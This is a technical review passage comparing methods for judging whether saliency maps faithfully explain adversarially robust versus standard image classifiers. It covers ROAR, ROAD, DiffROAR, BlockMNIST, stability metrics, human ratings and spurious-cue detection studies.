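Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, computed both scores for five ImageNet architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The robust models did better on Deletion and the standard models did better on Insertion, for every group of explanation methods. The likely reason is that the robust models are less confident. The standard ResNet-50 gave its predicted class an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one gave 0.56.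 If both probabilities fell to zero in a straight line as pixels were removed, the areas under the curves would be 0.45 and 0.28. The robust model would then score better on Deletion, and for the same reason worse on Insertion, even if the two maps were equally good.

Nourelahi and colleagues also checked whether the maps pointed to the object a person had marked with a box. Robust models did significantly better with gradient-based explanations, but not with GradCAM-type methods or methods that mask parts of the image. This check assumes the network uses the object and not its surroundings, so it measures plausibility.

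A network may also fail on images with blanked pixels simply because it has never seen such images. Hooker and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which removes the pixels from every training and test image and trains a new network on the modified training images. If the new network does badly, the removed pixels were informative.

But the holes themselves can be informative, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map leads us to remove the object, and the new network can then read the answer from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals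 about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left-hand side determines how well the new network can do. The test is supposed to measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. The third term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the altered image, which happens when every removed pixel gets a special value.

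Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the mask hard to see by filling each removed pixel with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours. It also skips the retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a ROAD test because ordinary insertion and deletion tests can leak information through the mask.

But ROAD does not make scores from different models comparable. For example, a fragile model might lose 20 points of accuracy when we remove pixels at random and 25 when we remove the pixels its map ranks highest. A more robust model might lose 5 points at random and 15 with its map. The fragile model gets the higher score, although its map adds only 5 points to the loss from random removal, compared with 10 for the robust model.

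### DiffROAR

A comparison within each model avoids part of this problem. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large derivatives matter more than pixels with small ones. Their method, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a standard or robust model and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the predicted class's logit gradient.
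2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy on the bottom pixels from the test accuracy on the top pixels.

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest derivatives were more useful than those with the largest. Shah and colleagues averaged each score over five runs.

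| Dataset | Network | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at $k=10$% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two hidden layers | About the same as random for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative below $k=40$% | Mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative below $k=40$% | Mostly positive |

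A larger training budget $\varepsilon$ raised the scores on all four datasets, for both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Gradients of the loss showed the same pattern, but the signed derivatives did not, so the useful information was in the size of a derivative, even in robust models.

This is the strongest evidence that robust models have more faithful maps, and the difference is large. But DiffROAR sets the removed pixels to zero, which leaves the mask visible. If a robust model's top pixels trace the outline of a horse, a new network could recognise the horse from the outline without using the pixel values. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the gaps with random noise, but a patch of noise is also easy to see.

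The results at $k=50$% are more reassuring. At that level, the pixels kept in one copy are the pixels removed from the other, so both masks have the same outline and reveal the same amount about the class. Any difference in accuracy must therefore involve the pixel values. The robust networks on SVHN scored above zero at 50%, as they did at every level below 100%.

DiffROAR also shows only that a new network can use the chosen pixels, not that the original network did. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes networks with the same architecture learn the same features. If a standard ResNet depends on scattered fine detail, a faithful map would show that detail but score low whenever other pixels were more useful to a new network.

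### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues avoided relying on a second network by building a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each BlockMNIST image stacks two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that is unrelated to the class. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

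The standard networks' gradient maps nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the maps of networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to "feature leakage", in which a map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. When they fixed the digit at the top of every image, the standard networks' maps highlighted only the digit.

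They also proved that leakage can occur in an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer. Each input in their model has $d$ blocks, and the evidence lies in one of the first $d/2$. One of the classifiers that separate the classes by the widest margin has a loss gradient with the same length in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero in the rest. With $d=10$, its map highlights five blocks equally, although only one contains any evidence.

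A small calculation suggests why robustness helps. Take five numbers, one of which is 1 or −1 while the rest are 0. The class is the sign of the non-zero number. The rule

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.35, the budget in one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, can lower the score of a positive example from 1 to $1-5\times0.35=-0.75$, which reverses the decision.

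If the model instead ignores any number between −0.35 and 0.35, and moves any number outside that range 0.35 closer to zero before adding them up, the clean score is 0.65. The attacker can reduce it to 0.30 but cannot change its sign, because pushing the four zeros down by 0.35 has no effect. The gradient is now 1 at the position with the evidence and 0 at the others. The trained networks behaved the same way. The standard network gave all five positions equal weight, and the robust one highlighted only the position with the evidence.

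This example fits the spectral explanation poorly, because the fragile rule is linear and the robust rule's cleaner map comes from adding kinks to the function.

The standard network's gradient map is also accurate in one sense, since it shows that drawing a faint digit over the line pattern would change the network's output. It is unfaithful only if we read it as showing which pixels produced the current output. Shah and colleagues similarly call the effect natural in hindsight but misleading, because people usually want a map to show what mattered in the given image. For that purpose, the robust network's map is the better explanation.

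### Sparsity, stability and ratings

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measures several properties of the same saliency maps. It compares standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing step. This step blurs the network's feature maps after the first convolutional or residual block, remixes the channels and adds the result back to the original feature maps, so it acts on spatial frequency inside the network.

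They averaged their scores over 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly. The table gives the results for raw gradients.

| Dataset | Training | Sparsity (Gini) | Output-side instability (ROS) | Faithfulness (ROAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
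| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Standard | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

The Gini index is higher when a few pixels hold most of the map's total magnitude. Independent Gaussian noise scores about 0.41, so the standard model's CIFAR-10 map was only a little sparser than noise, while the robust model's was much sparser. The ROAD score is the average fall in performance as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, so higher is better. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised sparsity by 0.19 but ROAD by only 0.03. On Fashion-MNIST, sparsity rose by 0.20 and ROAD fell slightly. So a map can become much sparser without its ranking of important pixels becoming much more accurate.

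The Imagenette models are a weak test of robustness. Their adversarial training used a budget of only 1/255 and raised accuracy under attack from 1.6% to 12.2%, compared with a rise from 4.8% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10. The Imagenette maps barely changed, which is unsurprising given the small gain in robustness.

Smoothing raised the Imagenette ROAD score from 0.13 to 0.19, although accuracy under attack barely changed (13.5%). This gives some support to the idea that removing high frequencies improves explanations directly. But with Integrated Gradients, the ROAD score on the same dataset fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.38. The tables also include no score for removing pixels at random, so the increase may only reflect the smoothed network being more sensitive to missing pixels.

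Stability differs from faithfulness. Shah and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but useless, while a faithful explanation of an unstable model must be unstable. Bhusal and colleagues measured stability in two ways. To test input stability, they added Gaussian noise to an image without changing the predicted class, then compared the explanation maps from before and after for visual similarity. Adversarial training made the maps more similar, and smoothing increased the similarity further.

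They link this kind of stability to low curvature. For a model with one layer, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, the gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$, and moving the input from $x$ to $x'$ changes the gradient by at most

$$\sup\lvert H''\rvert\;\lVert w\rVert_2^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert_2 .$$

In this model, the map's pattern is always $w$, so only its size and sign can change. The bound illustrates the connection with curvature but can't explain why the pattern changes in a deep network.

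The output-side measure, called relative output stability (ROS), is

$$\mathrm{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\rVert}{\max\!\big(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

where $\phi$ is the map, $z$ is the vector of logits, and $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A lower value is better, and adversarial training raised it on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that it can make explanations change even when the logits barely do.

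Part of this result may come from the formula. A robust model's logits should move less under a small perturbation, which makes the denominator smaller. If noise changes both maps by 20% but moves the standard model's logits by 2 and the robust model's by 1, ROS is 0.1 for the standard model and 0.2 for the robust one. Dividing by $\phi(x)$ also raises ROS for sparse maps, because they have many derivatives near zero. A derivative that rises from 0.001 to 0.002 has changed by 100%, even though the difference would not be visible in the map.

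Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The participants did not know which model had produced each map. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they rated whether the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

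| Rating | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When participants saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed model's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained model's, and 15% chose the standard model's. Some described the standard maps as too noisy and the adversarially trained ones as sharper but incomplete.

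These ratings measure plausibility. Participants saw a picture and a map, and the task gave them no way to tell if the map was wrong. They might have rated a map that only traced the object's edges just as highly. To measure faithfulness, the study would have had to ask them to predict something about the model, such as whether its answer would change if the highlighted area were covered. On CIFAR-10, ratings rose a lot but ROAD rose only a little, which suggests that people were responding mostly to appearance.

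### Adding the map to the image

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about robust models. They found that Deletion and Insertion contradicted each other even within one model. GradCAM did worse than random on Deletion but was the only method to beat random on Insertion. (They computed it at the first convolutional layer instead of the last, which may have contributed.)

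Their alternative does not remove any pixels. It repeatedly adds a scaled copy of the map $a$ to the image,

$$x_{s+1}=x_s+0.1\,a,$$

and records how quickly accuracy falls compared with adding random noise. A faster fall counts as more faithful, on the ground that a good map should disturb the pixels that matter most.

Nielsen and colleagues applied the test to a standard ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions. They tested on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. Raw gradients and SmoothGrad were the only methods that consistently beat random noise. The Bayesian network did best with raw gradients, but no model was more faithful than the others across all explanation methods and datasets. They concluded that robust networks produce more plausible maps but are not more explainable in general.

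This is weak evidence about adversarial training, because the robust ResNet was trained on Gaussian noise rather than adversarial perturbations. The score would also be unfair to an adversarially trained network, because adding a loss gradient to an image is essentially a gradient attack. To first order, adding $\varepsilon g$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2^2$. If one network's gradients were 50 times smaller than another's, its loss would rise 2,500 times less, and it would look less faithful. Rescaling all maps to the same length only reduces this factor to 50.

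Comparing the fall in accuracy with the fall caused by random noise doesn't solve the problem either. Standard networks often tolerate random noise far better than attacks of the same size, so they have the most accuracy left to lose when the perturbation follows the gradient. Adversarial training is designed to narrow this difference. The method can reasonably rank several maps of one network, but between networks it favors those that are less robust to attacks.

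### Reliance on backgrounds

The localisation results of Nourelahi and colleagues suggest that robust models rely more on the object. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found signs that robust models rely on it less. The study tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten for each attack norm, on images that broke the usual link between object and background.

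One test pasted objects from ImageNet onto new backgrounds, taken either from the same class or from a random one. The drop in accuracy between the two versions shows how much a model relies on the background. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models had a larger drop than the corresponding standard model. For a ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, random backgrounds cut accuracy by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. In a second test, with land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds, all ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the $\ell_\infty$ models had larger accuracy gaps than the standard models.

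Robust models are generally less accurate, which could have exaggerated these differences. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each model's accuracy by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. On noisy or blurred images, where the backgrounds still match the objects, this ratio was about the same for all models. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, it was lower for the robust models.

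Their theory for linear regression explains why the attack norm matters. Suppose the object and the background carry nearly the same information. If their signals are equally strong, like two neighbouring pixels that are always equally bright, $\ell_2$ training favours dividing the weight between them, while $\ell_\infty$ training favours no particular split. But if the background signal is three times as strong, it needs only a third of the weight, so $\ell_\infty$ training also favours using the background.

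Robust models can rely more on backgrounds even though their gradient maps show clearer objects, possibly because background evidence is spread thinly over many pixels. Suppose 40,000 background pixels each have a derivative of 0.001, and 500 pixels on the object's edges each have a derivative of 0.05. The map shows bright edges on a nearly black background. Yet brightening the whole background by 0.1 raises the output by 4, while brightening all the edge pixels by 0.1 raises it by only 2.5. A sparse map can therefore hide something important even when every derivative in it is exact. This explanation for the background reliance is untested, because neither group measured both background reliance and gradient maps on the same networks.

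### Planted shortcuts

The most practical test of a map is whether it helps someone discover that a model has learned the wrong thing. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added false cues to training images of hands, knees and dogs. The cues were a striped pattern, a blurred background, and a small hospital tag that appeared only in images of a single class. They counted a model as having learned a cue if adding it to other images switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. They then compared these models with normal models that ignored the cue.

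For the tag, they compared each gradient map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a visual similarity index where 1 is a perfect match. All the images in the table contain the tag.

| Task | Model that relies on the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps of models that relied on the tag highlighted it, but the maps of normal models highlighted it almost as much, and even more on the dog images. A tag has sharp edges, and gradient maps can trace edges whether or not the model relies on them. None of the explanation methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

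Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For models that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps did not lead people to reject the faulty models. A warning about possible cues did not lower the answer further. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect shortcuts that nobody has identified in advance.

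Adebayo and colleagues used only ordinarily trained models, so we do not know whether the cleaner maps of robust models would help. The BlockMNIST results give some reason for hope, because the robust networks' maps did not highlight an uninformative pattern with sharp edges. A blurred background would probably remain difficult, because the evidence is spread over many pixels.

### Different maps from different training runs

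In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish three kinds of skin lesion, using 2,400 photographs. The gradient maps of the adversarially trained networks were sharper and mostly highlighted the lesion. The researchers judged this by eye because they considered the available scores unsuitable. Those scores rely on perturbing the input, which they thought made less sense for models trained to resist perturbations.

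The maps depended heavily on the $\ell_2$ training budget. For one image, the network trained with a budget of 1 mainly highlighted hairs across the skin, while networks with larger budgets highlighted the lesion. In one comparison, a budget of 4 gave fairly clear maps for three of the four images and a noisy map for the fourth. At budgets of 8 or more, the maps were very noisy.

Margeloiu and colleagues also covered patches of the images and measured how much the predicted probability fell, which tests more directly how much the network depends on each area. The network with a budget of 4.5 depended mainly on the lesion, but those with budgets of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 showed no coherent pattern. In another test, they trained several networks that differed only in the random seed, which changes the order of the training images. The gradient maps still differed noticeably, but the researchers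 do not specify whether these networks were adversarially trained.

They interpret the differences between seeds as a weakness of gradient maps, and suggest adjusting the training budget for each image to get the clearest explanation. However, changing the budget or the seed produces a different network, which may base the same diagnosis on different features. If the network with a budget of 1 does rely on hairs, its map is the most useful of the set because it reveals a fault. Choosing a larger budget for that image would replace the map with a more attractive one from another network and leave the fault in place.

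Likewise, a robust model's map may not explain a standard model's answer. In Bhusal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the standard network classified 90.9% of clean images correctly and the adversarially trained one 80.5%. The standard network was therefore right and the robust one wrong on at least 10.4% of the images, and on those the robust network's map could not explain the standard network's answer. Even where the two networks agree, they may rely on different evidence, as the results on backgrounds suggest. A hospital that wants a robust network's clearer maps therefore has to use that network's diagnoses too, and accept their lower accuracy.
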